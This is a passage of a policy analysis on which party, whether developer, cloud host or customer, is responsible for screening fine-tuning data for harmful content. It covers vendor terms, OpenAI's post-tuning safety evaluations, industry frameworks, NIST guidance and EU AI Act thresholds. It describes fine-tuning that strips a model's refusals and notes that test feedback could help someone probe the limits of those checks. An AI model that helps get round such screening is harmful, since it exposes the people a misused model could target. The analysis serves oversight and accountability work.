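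Before the release, OpenAI itself filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the models' original training data, so someone who removed the refusals would have less of it to draw on. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biological and chemical weapons and in cyberattacks, then tested whether it reached "High" capability under the company's safety framework. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that level.

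This is useful evidence about the worst harms, and OpenAI could produce it without seeing any customer's data. But the test measured what a tuned model could do, not whether it would still refuse harmful requests. A model far below "High" capability can still write a convincing letter to defraud a pensioner. The test also doesn't address accidental damage, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model to cause harm.

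OpenAI says that after gpt-oss is released, "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" in some contexts to match those on its own services. It adds that "other stakeholders" will make their own decisions about safety. These presumably include companies that host gpt-oss, but OpenAI doesn't assign hosts a specific task in that passage.

Hosts could also screen training data with gpt-oss-safeguard, which an OpenAI help article describes as a pair of open models that classify text according to a safety policy the user writes. A host could write a policy that distinguishes a violent passage labelled "violent" from an answer that encourages violence. Such a policy would help in cases like Ayala's classifier, which Microsoft's filter rejected.

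### Two open-weight policies from 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that also runs the fine-tuning platform Tinker, comes closer to making hosts responsible. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated on 15 July 2026, covers the company's model weights and "any modified version", so a tuned model is subject to the same rules as the original. Anyone who lets others use the models through a product or service is "responsible for their compliance as well".

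A host that sold tuning of these models would fit that description. Unlike Meta's ban on "allowing" misuse, the clause doesn't seem to depend on what the host knew, so a host could not easily excuse itself by saying it had never looked at a customer's file. This gives hosts a reason to screen files, though Thinking Machines Lab doesn't tell them to and states no penalty for not doing so. The host owes this duty to the company, not to the people a tuned model might harm.

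Thinking Machines Lab is both developer and host when customers tune its models on Tinker, where separate service terms also apply. The model policy contains bans and a duty to disclose known risks, but no promise that the company will check training data or test tuned models.

Meta took a looser approach in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers. The model's Hugging Face page, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence, offers the full weights for "fine-tuning and research", and refers to a usage policy. Meta "strongly" recommends adding guardrails and says companies building on the model "should perform their own safety testing".

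The page is firmer about systems built on Muse Glimmer that people under 18 may use. Those who deploy such a system "are responsible for ensuring" that they have fully assessed and mitigated the risks. This would apply to the maker of the tutor for high-school students. To assess the risks fully, the firm would have to test the model after tuning it, because Meta's published ratings describe the model before tuning. Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and infers the same for cyberattacks and loss of control. The page doesn't report a test of a maliciously tuned version like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

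A host can pass along a model developer's terms without adding a check of its own. NVIDIA offers a trial service for Muse Glimmer. It tells users that it did not develop the model, refers them to the original model card and applies its own terms to the service.

### How far the developers' reason extends

Developers have good reason to leave the safety of tuned open models to others, because they cannot see what people do with released weights. Meta says that it cannot view a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone publishes them or sends them to Meta. If a customer tunes Llama on its own machines, neither Meta nor a host receives the dataset, so Meta could not keep a promise to screen it.

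Meta's inability to see the training file is a much weaker reason not to require screening when a host runs the job, because the host's software reads the file. Meta could make screening a condition of offering Llama for tuning. It already sets detailed conditions on other subjects. For example, products built on Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama", and Meta explains that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough.

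Meta could ask the public to report hosts that broke such a condition, as it already does for violations of its bans, which it also can't observe directly. A researcher with permission from Meta and the host could also submit a harmful test file to see whether the host rejected it. Meta already considers researchers' requests for uses that its policy prohibits, case by case.

A better objection is that people who want a harmful model could download the weights and avoid hosts that screen. Some would, but others lack the hardware or skill. The same objection applies to Microsoft's checks.

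### Claude on Amazon's cloud

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so it has more control over who tunes its models than developers that release theirs. AWS prevents Anthropic from seeing customers' datasets or tuned models, but Anthropic can set conditions when it supplies a model to AWS. It set conditions on the use of Claude Fable 5, requiring AWS to keep traffic for 30 days and allow human review.

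For fine-tuning, the best evidence of a similar condition is the AWS error message about material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. Anthropic may require AWS to run the tests behind that message, in which case it could demand an explanation from AWS when they fail. Or AWS may have chosen to run them to avoid breaching the licence itself, and may be free to stop. The message doesn't show which is true, and neither company makes a public commitment in it.

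The question still matters for current customers. The software company Tessl (2026) briefly reported, in an article about changes to the fine-tuning market, that businesses could still tune Claude through Bedrock. It did not specify which Claude models were available or on what terms.

Azure follows a similar pattern. Microsoft documents checks on the data and the trained model for OpenAI's closed models but not for open-weight ones. Developers of closed models may require such checks in their contracts. Hosts may also decide themselves that more powerful models need more care. When Microsoft announced its checks, it did not list a demand from OpenAI among its reasons.

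### OpenAI as developer and host

OpenAI cannot leave the work to a separate host when customers tune a model through its own service. It makes a clear commitment there about the trained model rather than the data. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* (copy of June 2026), the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm after training. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI "blocks the fine-tuned model from deployment".

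OpenAI's categories are broader than the four that Microsoft lists. One, "illicit", covers advice on committing illicit acts, so checks for it should detect a model that explains how to defraud pensioners. Such a model could pass Microsoft's published tests. Other categories cover hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, with a separate one for sexual content involving minors. Four are vague because OpenAI defines them by its own policies. For example, it describes "advice" as guidance "that violates our policies".

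OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category. Suppose the model gives *n* answers in category *c*, and *f* of them fail. If the threshold is a maximum share *t*, the model passes only if

*f*/*n* ≤ *t* in every one of the 13 categories.

OpenAI does not publish *n* or *t*. A single failed category blocks a model, so small chances of error can add up. If an acceptable model had an independent 2% chance of failing each of the 13 categories through bad luck, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%. OpenAI may use large enough samples to make such errors rare, but outsiders can't check.

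In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini model had failed, although the same dataset, settings and random seed had previously produced a model that passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again". This is only one case, but it suggests that a model's result can depend on when OpenAI tests it as well as on the model.

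OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed and suggests adding training examples to correct the problem. This feedback is more useful to a well-meaning customer than a bare rejection, but it also helps someone looking for the limits of the test. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits its purpose. As with Microsoft's fixed limits, the tutoring firm could not learn from a pass whether its model refused less often than before.

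It is also unclear whether the tests cover every usable version of a model. OpenAI saves a copy after each pass through the training data and lets customers use the last three. Its description of the testing refers to "the resulting model" and does not mention the earlier copies.

#### The undocumented check on uploaded data

OpenAI's guide is much less specific about the training file. It asks for at least ten examples in a particular format and says that OpenAI uses the file to update the model's weights. It does not mention searching for harmful content.

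OpenAI has nevertheless run such a search. In a forum thread from the time of GPT-3.5, *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare customer complained that OpenAI had flagged several lines of a training file, although the same lines passed its public moderation tool. Another customer said the same mismatch often involved harmless text, such as a celebrity's name. Fraser and colleagues, who tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025, also wrote that OpenAI screened uploads.

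OpenAI therefore seems to do more than it promises. It has publicly committed to testing tuned models, but its guide doesn't commit it to screening files. A company that both develops a model and hosts its tuning may not promise even the testing. Google does both for Gemini, and its tuning instructions promise neither a search of the data nor a safety test of the model.

#### A commitment on a closing service

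OpenAI is now closing the service to which this commitment applies. OpenAI's *Model optimization* (copy of August 2026) says that it is moving its fine-tuning guides into "legacy documentation". In its list of discontinued products from the same month, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
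| 30 November 2026 | Planned closure of Evals, OpenAI's platform for testing models |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |

Under this schedule, customers can still tune models for about five weeks after they lose access to the testing platform that OpenAI's guide recommends. OpenAI suggests moving to another tool, Promptfoo. Existing tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so some will remain in use long after the last training job.

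Customers who still want to tune a model after that will have to go elsewhere. Tessl lists the remaining options as open models, Gemini on Google's cloud and Claude on Bedrock. Neither Google nor AWS has published a commitment to test every tuned model. Azure is the closest replacement. In May 2026, customers could still tune GPT-4.1 there, and Microsoft described checks on both the training data and the tuned model.

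## Industry and government frameworks that assign safety duties across the supply chain

In the documents discussed so far, hosts and developers described their own duties. Several industry groups and governments have also divided AI safety work among developers, hosts and customers, but none of the provisions below directs a host to search a customer's tuning data for harmful content. The EU AI Act, the only law among them, transfers duties to a company that modifies a model, but an ordinary fine-tuning job falls far below the threshold.

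### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also published Manral's proposal, maintains a catalogue of security measures that companies can adopt and have auditors check. When the catalogue launched, the Alliance said the guidance for each role was rooted in "principles of shared security responsibility" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 measures, called control objectives.

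Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles. The last column below applies them to hosted fine-tuning.

| Role | Definition, shortened | Likely party in hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes base or fine-tuned models | Developer, and perhaps the customer |
| Orchestrated service provider | Provides AI platforms that integrate and govern models | Host |
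| Cloud service provider | Delivers the underlying cloud infrastructure | Host, or a company it rents from |
| Application provider | Builds applications for end users | Customer, if it sells a product |
| AI customer | Consumes AI services, platforms or applications | Customer |

The maker of the school tutor could have three of these roles at once. A clinic that fine-tuned a model only for its own staff would fit the "model provider" role less well, because it does not distribute the model.

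One audit control requires every provider to "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually", but the scope of the audit policies depends on the provider's role. For developers, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes "training data selection" in that scope. For platforms, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) includes deployment infrastructure, connections between services, resource management and monitoring.

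Both sets of guidelines list "training datasets" among the evidence an audit should document, so an auditor could ask a host about its customers' files. But each company audits only what falls within its own "scope of responsibility", and a host could argue that the content of those files falls outside it.

Another control, DSP-24, concerns "training-data relevance and differentiation", in Bregkou's words. Data can be relevant to its purpose and still be harmful.

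The matrix is voluntary, and companies can submit a self-assessment to the Alliance's registry or seek certification from an outside auditor. The threats that Bregkou highlights, such as poisoned models and stolen weights, mostly endanger the company that owns the model. The audit guidance mentions "potential for misuse" as one factor in ranking problems, but it doesn't specifically identify customers who fine-tune models as a source of harm. A host could satisfy these audit controls without checking any customer's dataset.

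The cloud controls catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires fine-tuning data to come from "trusted, approved sources", to keep out malicious content and leaked sensitive data. Like the sanitization control in Google's Secure AI Framework, this requirement would do little against a customer who writes the harmful examples itself. It also doesn't specify whether the host or the customer must vet the source.

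### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) aims to end disputes over who is to blame when an AI system fails. Its central principle is "exactly one accountable party per activity".

CoSAI's responsibility chart lists the model provider as "Accountable" for "Model Fine-tuning & Customization", the application developer as "Responsible", and the cloud or platform provider as "Support". In charts of this kind, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for it.

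For Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, the row would make Anthropic accountable, the customer responsible and AWS a supporter. Anthropic would then have to answer for work that AWS does not let it inspect. AWS would have the smallest role of the three, even though its software reads the training file.

The row could also be read as treating the tuning customer as a model provider, since CoSAI's definition of model providers includes those who "significantly modify existing models for distribution". On that reading, the customer both does the work and is accountable for it. This would satisfy the principle of a single accountable party but would do little to protect against a customer who intends harm.

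CoSAI divides the work differently in its table for managed platforms such as Bedrock, Azure AI Services and Vertex AI. The customer is responsible for "training data management" and "fine-tuning decisions", and the provider is responsible for encryption, identity systems, computing infrastructure and "basic guardrails". This assigns tuning data fairly clearly to the customer, but it is less clear that managing the data includes judging whether it could harm other people. For those who supply training data, CoSAI lists the duties of quality assurance, tracking where the data came from, compliance, privacy and classification.

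CoSAI gives providers one duty that comes closer to screening. Companies that serve models should ensure "the integrity of models and datasets" when they load them, and keep malicious or compromised files from running. However, CoSAI explicitly separates this role from training and tuning, and integrity usually means only that nobody has tampered with a file.

CoSAI presents attention to training data as one of its improvements, and lists "Training data governance" as "Not addressed" in earlier models, including Manral's. That is a little unfair to Manral, who asked some customers to validate their training data. CoSAI's new material mainly concerns the developer's original training data. It asks developers to verify sources and licences, test for bias and keep a record from raw data to finished model.

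Under the framework, companies should also provide evidence that they have met their responsibilities. A developer should supply at least a model card, documents on its training data, and the results of bias evaluations and adversarial tests. CoSAI expects a cloud provider to supply an independent report on its security controls, a summary of penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and commitments on responding to incidents. A provider could supply all three without screening any datasets, and a customer could not tell from them whether it had.

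Adoption is voluntary, and CoSAI states that the framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures". It leaves those to regulation, contracts and companies' own policies. CoSAI expects users to follow rules on appropriate use, but in its main worked example, an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing personal data. The framework does not discuss customers who tune a model to cause harm.

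### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The American standards agency NIST discusses that customer more directly in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of its guide (AI 800-1) to preventing people from deliberately using powerful models to cause serious harm. Among its possible safeguards, NIST advises companies to consider when to allow fine-tuning through an API (the interface through which customers' software reaches a model). It warns that such fine-tuning can weaken protection "by letting users train the model on data related to dangerous tasks", or by making the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

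NIST's description of harmful fine-tuning is accurate, and it treats the tuning customer as a possible source of harm. But the resulting advice is to consider whether to offer tuning at all. NIST doesn't suggest offering it and checking each dataset, which Microsoft says it does for OpenAI's models.

The same list includes filtering out training examples that could make misuse more likely. NIST puts this under improving the model's training, along with teaching the model to refuse and making its safeguards harder to remove by later fine-tuning. A host could apply the same kind of filter to customers' files, but NIST does not ask it to.

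NIST addresses most of the guide to the original developer and describes the roles of other companies more briefly. Three of those descriptions could apply to hosted fine-tuning:

- Compute providers, such as cloud companies, "can implement physical and cybersecurity practices to protect model weights".
- Model hosting platforms, which distribute models and datasets, can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and can monitor for it and report it.
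- Companies that adapt models can use the developer's information to manage the risks of their own version, with particular attention to safeguards before release and monitoring afterward.

A company that runs a customer's tuning job does more than provide compute, but it doesn't simply distribute models either, so neither description fits it exactly. NIST also uses permissive wording, mostly describing what these companies "can" do.

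The guide's scope excludes many cases in which fine-tuning weakens a model. NIST leaves out accidental harm, so the tutoring firm's mistake would not count. The guide also covers only models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously endanger public safety. Most research on harmless tuning data used smaller models.

The guide is more useful on outside scrutiny. NIST recommends regular public reports on a model's safeguards and how they apply to each way of distributing it, including access to a version fine-tuned by another company. It also recommends a "safe harbor", which is a promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith. Such a promise from AWS would let researchers test Bedrock with harmful data without risking suspension.

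The practices in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* are voluntary, and the agency invited comments until 15 March 2025. A host could follow the guidelines' advice for compute providers and hosting platforms without checking any dataset.

### Guidance for open models

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in 2024. The paper divides the parties into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. Separating adapters from hosting services works well when someone downloads Llama, tunes it on their own computer and uploads the result to Hugging Face, since the site receives only the finished model. But in hosted fine-tuning, the customer chooses the data and the host carries out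 the training, so both do part of the adapter's work.

Any duty the guidance gives to adapters, including duties about misuse, could go unmet, because a host could say that its customer was the adapter while the customer might assume that the host had checked the job. The guidance is also voluntary, so a host would not break any rule by leaving datasets unchecked.

### When modifying a model transfers duties under the EU AI Act

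The EU AI Act, which is binding law, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. A company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to what it changed.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, an organization that modifies a model becomes a provider, as an indicative threshold, if its training uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the organization cannot find out that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the Act.

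A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose a developer trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A customer then tunes it on a file the size of the one the Canadian researchers used, with 14,624 examples and five passes. If each example has 500 tokens, the job processes about 36.6 million tokens.

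| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning job | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.66 × 10⁷) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The job is about 137,000 times too small to make the customer a provider. If the customer did not know the original figure and used one third of 10²³ as the threshold instead, the job would still be about 19,000 times too small.

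A bigger model would not change the first result, because *N* appears in both calculations and cancels out. The customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. Nebius accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes, or roughly 1.25 billion tokens at four bytes each, so a customer with the largest permitted file would have to train on it about 4,000 times.

The ordinary tuning customer therefore stays well below the threshold, and the developer remains the provider of the original model. The threshold also measures only the amount of training, not its effect. A few hundred harmful examples would use far less computing power than the job above, yet could do more damage than a large harmless dataset. The rule thus does not treat the customer as a likely source of harm. A host could tell whether a job crossed the threshold by counting tokens, without judging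 the content of any example.

### How practitioners explain the division

In an article published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, compliance specialist ShanShan Pa uses cars to explain shared responsibility. The model's developer is the manufacturer, the AI platform is a dealership or rental company, and the customer is the driver. Pa writes that if drivers "speed or cause an accident, the responsibility is theirs." The article is one specialist's commentary, not a standard.

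Pa makes customers responsible for ensuring their training data complies with intellectual-property and privacy law, and for using AI responsibly and ethically. The second duty could cover harmful training examples, but the specific duties don't mention them. Pa is also stricter with platforms than most of the frameworks are. A platform must follow the developer's terms, pass them on to customers in plain language, and make sure customers' use does not violate them. For platforms that integrate models, the article recommends content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logs, partly to "prevent misuse of the underlying models by your customers".

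This treats the customer as a possible source of harm and gives the platform some responsibility for stopping it. Screening tuning data would be a natural way to do so, although Pa doesn't list it. The article discusses customer-generated training data in the context of a platform using it to improve its own models, and calls for consent and a way to opt out.

The comparison with cars works for prompting a finished model but fits fine-tuning less well, because the fine-tuning customer is changing the car, not just driving it. Someone who asks a dealership's workshop to disconnect the brakes is responsible for asking, but the mechanics can see what the job is. A host that trains a model on a customer's file is in a similar position, except that its software can complete the training without anyone looking at the file.

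## Whether the division leaves no party publicly accountable

The table compares what the hosts have published on responsibility, checks, consequences and outside scrutiny. Only Microsoft describes searching training data for harmful content as a regular step, and only for OpenAI's models.

| Service | Responsible for the content | Stated check of training data for harm | If the data fails | What outsiders can see |
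|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Customer, for its "data input" | No commitment, but an error message mentions automated tests | Job fails, perhaps at the customer's expense | No thresholds or results |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Customer, in general terms | Yes, for four kinds of harm | Job fails free of charge | Categories and consequences, but no thresholds or results |
| Microsoft, open-weight models | Customer, in general terms | None | Not stated | No thresholds or results |
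| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Unclear | None | Not stated | No thresholds or results |
| Nscale (tuning offline since May 2026) | Customer | None | Possible removal or suspension | No thresholds or results |
| GreenNode | Customer | None | Not stated | No thresholds or results |
| Oracle | Not stated | None | Not stated | No thresholds or results |
| Nebius | Customer, "solely" | None | Possible suspension | No thresholds or results |
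| OpenAI's own service (closing in stages) | Customer must follow the usage policies | Not in the tuning guide, but error messages reveal one | Job fails | Categories for the later model test, but no thresholds or results |

### One dataset at each host

Suppose a parcel company wants a chatbot that answers customers in its own style, so it uploads 2,000 old help-desk chats without reading them. In 40 of the chats, a customer threatens a driver or insults the driver's nationality, and the employee replies calmly. In ten others, an angry employee replies with threats and slurs. Those ten are the problem, because training makes the model more likely to give answers like those in the file. The company would want to keep the 40 calm replies because they would teach the model to stay polite under abuse.

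If the company tunes Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, AWS makes the company responsible for the data it inputs. The job might stop with AWS's error message about material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. From the message, the company would know to look through its file, but not which chats or what kind of harm to look for. If the tests missed the ten chats, AWS "may" run classifiers on the finished model, according to its June 2026 text. AWS lists no such error message for Meta's models or Amazon's own.

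The company would get the clearest answer on Azure. If it tunes GPT-4o, Microsoft checks the file for violence and hate before training. If the content is too severe, the job fails and Microsoft names the categories. The error that Ayala received in February 2025 also had a heading for sample line numbers, which would help the company find the chats. But the filter might flag all 50, since Microsoft doesn't say whether it assesses the employee's reply separately from the customer's message. A company in a hurry could delete the 40 useful chats along with the ten harmful ones. If the ten got through, Microsoft would still test the trained model. Microsoft describes neither the file check nor the model test for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same platform.

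If the company fine-tuned Gemini, it could clean the data with the two tools that Curry and Beanish recommend. One would mask the customers' names and the other would check for statistical anomalies, but neither would check for threats. Google documents no content check, so the fine-tuning job would presumably finish normally.

Nscale's table made the company, as the customer, responsible for the file's content. Nscale's usage policy might have forbidden storing it, but Nscale described no check that would have found the ten chats. By default, Nscale also trained models to predict prompts as well as answers, so the model would also have learned to write the abusive messages in the prompts of the 40 harmless chats. GreenNode and Nebius likewise make the customer responsible for content and describe no search for harmful examples. Oracle describes no such search either.

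On OpenAI's own service, the result would depend on how many harmful examples OpenAI tolerates, a number it does not publish. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer quoted an error message saying that OpenAI's moderation system had blocked an "unsafe training file" because "it contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or because it was intended to produce outputs that violated them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few. The ten harmful chats make up 0.5% of the parcel company's file, and the company could not know whether OpenAI would accept that.

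If the file passed, OpenAI would test the trained model for its 13 categories of harm. A job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI spent seven seconds validating the files, trained the model for about 47 minutes and then began the evaluation. The job failed because of an internal error in the evaluation, so a failed job doesn't always mean something is wrong with the data.

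### The argument that nobody answers for screening

The claim that no party is publicly accountable for screening rests on four premises:

1. Hosts' documents make the customer responsible for the content of the training data.
2. The customer may be the source of the harm, or may not know about it.
3. Hosts do not commit to screening the data.
4. Developers pass the duty on to hosts and customers.

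Supporters of the claim conclude that nobody answers to the public when harmful data gets through.

The premise about customers' responsibility is mostly right. Nscale, GreenNode and Nebius explicitly assign responsibility for content to the customer, and AWS and Microsoft do so more loosely. Google's position is unclear, and Oracle doesn't assign it. But a provider cannot settle who is responsible just by publishing a table of responsibilities. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how the European Union's highest court has dealt with a similar problem in data protection law. The court gives more weight to who actually influences the processing of personal data than to what the contract provides. An organisation can be responsible for processing even if it never had access to the data. These rulings don't cover threats in a training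 file, but they show that a court can disregard the roles companies chose for themselves.

Customers can be malicious or unaware of the risks in their data. The parcel company doesn't know what is in its file, and Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Holding customers responsible still gives the parcel company a reason to read its chats before uploading them, but it does little when the customer wants a harmful model or wouldn't recognise a risky dataset after reading it.

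The premise that hosts make no commitment to screen training data is true of most hosts but not of Microsoft, which has published a commitment covering only some of the models it tunes. Bedrock is a partial exception because an error message suggests that it runs automated tests, though AWS says only that it "might" look for abuse. OpenAI checks training files, but in its guide it promises only to test the trained model.

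The premise about developers fits Meta, which leaves the safety of a tuned Llama model to the people who build with it. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI tests models tuned on its own service. Developers also often have no access to the tuning data. Microsoft says it doesn't share customers' content with model providers and runs the models on its own servers, with no live connection to the providers. Nscale also promised not to share tuning data with developers. Passing on a duty is reasonable if the next company can carry it out, but a developer that wants the host to screen the data should specify that requirement.

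Some developers may privately require cloud providers to screen tuning data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between the organisations that build and supply AI. For example, Anthropic's agreement with AWS might require AWS to screen tuning data for Claude, and an outsider wouldn't know.

Microsoft's commitment refutes the general premise about hosts, but the conclusion may still be true, because the commitment doesn't make Microsoft answerable to anyone harmed by a model that passed. The conclusion could also be false where the premise holds. A host that has promised nothing might still have to explain itself to a court or regulator under general law, and its web pages can't rule that out.

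None of the documents gives people outside the contract a right to an explanation when screening fails or never takes place. Nscale comes closest by promising to investigate reports from any person, but those reports concern customers' violations, not Nscale's own checks. Microsoft is open to some informal pressure, because a journalist could compare a failure with its published description of its screening. Google has published no commitment that would allow such a comparison.

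### A missing safeguard, a missing statement and a missing forum

"Nobody is accountable for screening" can describe three different problems. If nobody checks the file, a safeguard is missing, and the host would have to build or buy a filter. If the host checks the file but hasn't said so publicly, only a statement is missing. If the host checks the file and says so, but owes no explanation to anyone outside the contract, a forum is missing, in Bovens's sense of someone who can question the host and whose judgement can have consequences.

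OpenAI has not published a statement of how it checks uploaded files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer says OpenAI's public moderation tool approved almost all of a dataset, but OpenAI then rejected the file as unsafe. The customer asked whether the fine-tuning check was stricter and whether OpenAI added up the risk across the whole file. Another customer reported the same problem. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't answer either question. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* learned of a change to the safety tests from a forum reply. If paying customers have to learn about the checks this way, outsiders are unlikely to know more.

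It is unclear whether Google lacks the safeguard for Gemini or has it but does not say so. Google's *Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data* describes "checks on data for policy compliance" when someone configures a training job and before the job runs. The paper presents these checks as part of protecting data, so they are not evidence that Google looks for threats in a parcel company's chats. They do show that Google can check a dataset before training starts.

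*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) says that an accountability arrangement has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Microsoft's description of its safeguard for OpenAI's models makes clear that Microsoft runs the checks and which harms they cover, but it doesn't identify a forum, meaning anyone outside the contract to whom Microsoft must explain a failure. The paper also argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. For the parcel company's chatbot, this would include a customer it had threatened.

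Each problem needs its own remedy. A better filter at Microsoft would catch more harmful data, but it wouldn't give the threatened customer anyone to complain to. A regulator with the power to question hosts could ask Nscale why it had no filter, but its questions alone would not stop a harmful file. A statement takes the least effort to supply, and it makes the other remedies easier to obtain because it shows outsiders what is missing.

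### Why the problem of many hands explains only part of this

Scholars have worried for decades about harm to which many people contribute and for which nobody answers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials, and Bovens later took it up. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and she revisited that work as one of Cooper's co-authors. She identified four barriers to accountability:

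- Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to tell who is to blame.
- Developers treat faults as "bugs" that nobody could have avoided.
- People blame the computer.
- Companies claim ownership of software but deny liability for what it does.

Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Suppose the parcel company's chatbot threatens a customer. An employee wrote the original threats, a manager uploaded them unread, the host trained the model on them, and the developer gave the model safety training that the tuning undid. All four contributed to the harm, but it is less clear which of them acted faultily. The manager might say that the host should have caught the threats, and the host might point to its responsibility table.

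*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly redirect the blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including gaps between organisations in a supply chain.

"Cannot" is too strong for hosted fine-tuning, because Cobbe and colleagues are mainly concerned with longer and less stable chains, in which one company's software calls another's and the participants may change each time. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see what others in the chain are doing. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further along the chain.

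In a fine-tuning job, the host receives the training data directly from the customer, so the horizon doesn't hide it from the host. It may hide the data from the developer, and it may hide from the host how the customer will use the finished model. Cobbe and colleagues also accept that a single organisation can sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Complexity is a weak excuse for leaving screening unassigned in fine-tuning, because the parties are few, they have contracts, and the harmful examples pass through one company's systems before training starts.

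*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each participant's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The parcel company contributed the file and was best placed to know what was in it. The host controls the training and can stop the job. The developer contributed the base model but knows nothing about the file. By these criteria, the customer has a duty to choose its data carefully, but the host still has a duty to check it.

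In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) offer part of an explanation for why so few hosts accept that duty. They interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants commonly acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One engineer, who had built translation demonstrations from existing components, believed that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment who can't stop a buyer from using it to make gun barrels.

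Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the inner workings of the others. A responsibility table has a similar effect, because once it assigns "training data content" to the customer, an engineer at the host can treat the file's contents as outside the job. The interviews show how engineers think, but the people who write a host's terms may have other motives.

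In one interview, an engineer described a potential client that wanted "object tracking". She inspected the client's training videos and saw garment workers starting at six in the morning and finishing at nine at night. She realised that the system would report workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. The client's description had not revealed the problem, which she discovered only by looking at the data. Automated screening for violence and hate would not have flagged the videos.

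*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, summarises Thompson's proposed remedy for the problem of many hands. He recommends adding oversight bodies and assigning conflicting responsibilities to different entities. A host that screens data has such a conflict, because it earns money only from the jobs it accepts. The host could still run the filter, since it has the data, while a separate body reviewed how well the filter worked.

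Some lawyers would give the host a financial reason to screen training data. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes in its review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper that the many-hands problem has prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without proof that it was at fault. The threatened customer would then not have to work out who made the mistake. But the host might have to pay for harm that no reasonable filter could have caught, and it could respond by refusing to tune models for small or unfamiliar customers.

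### The case for leaving the data to the customer

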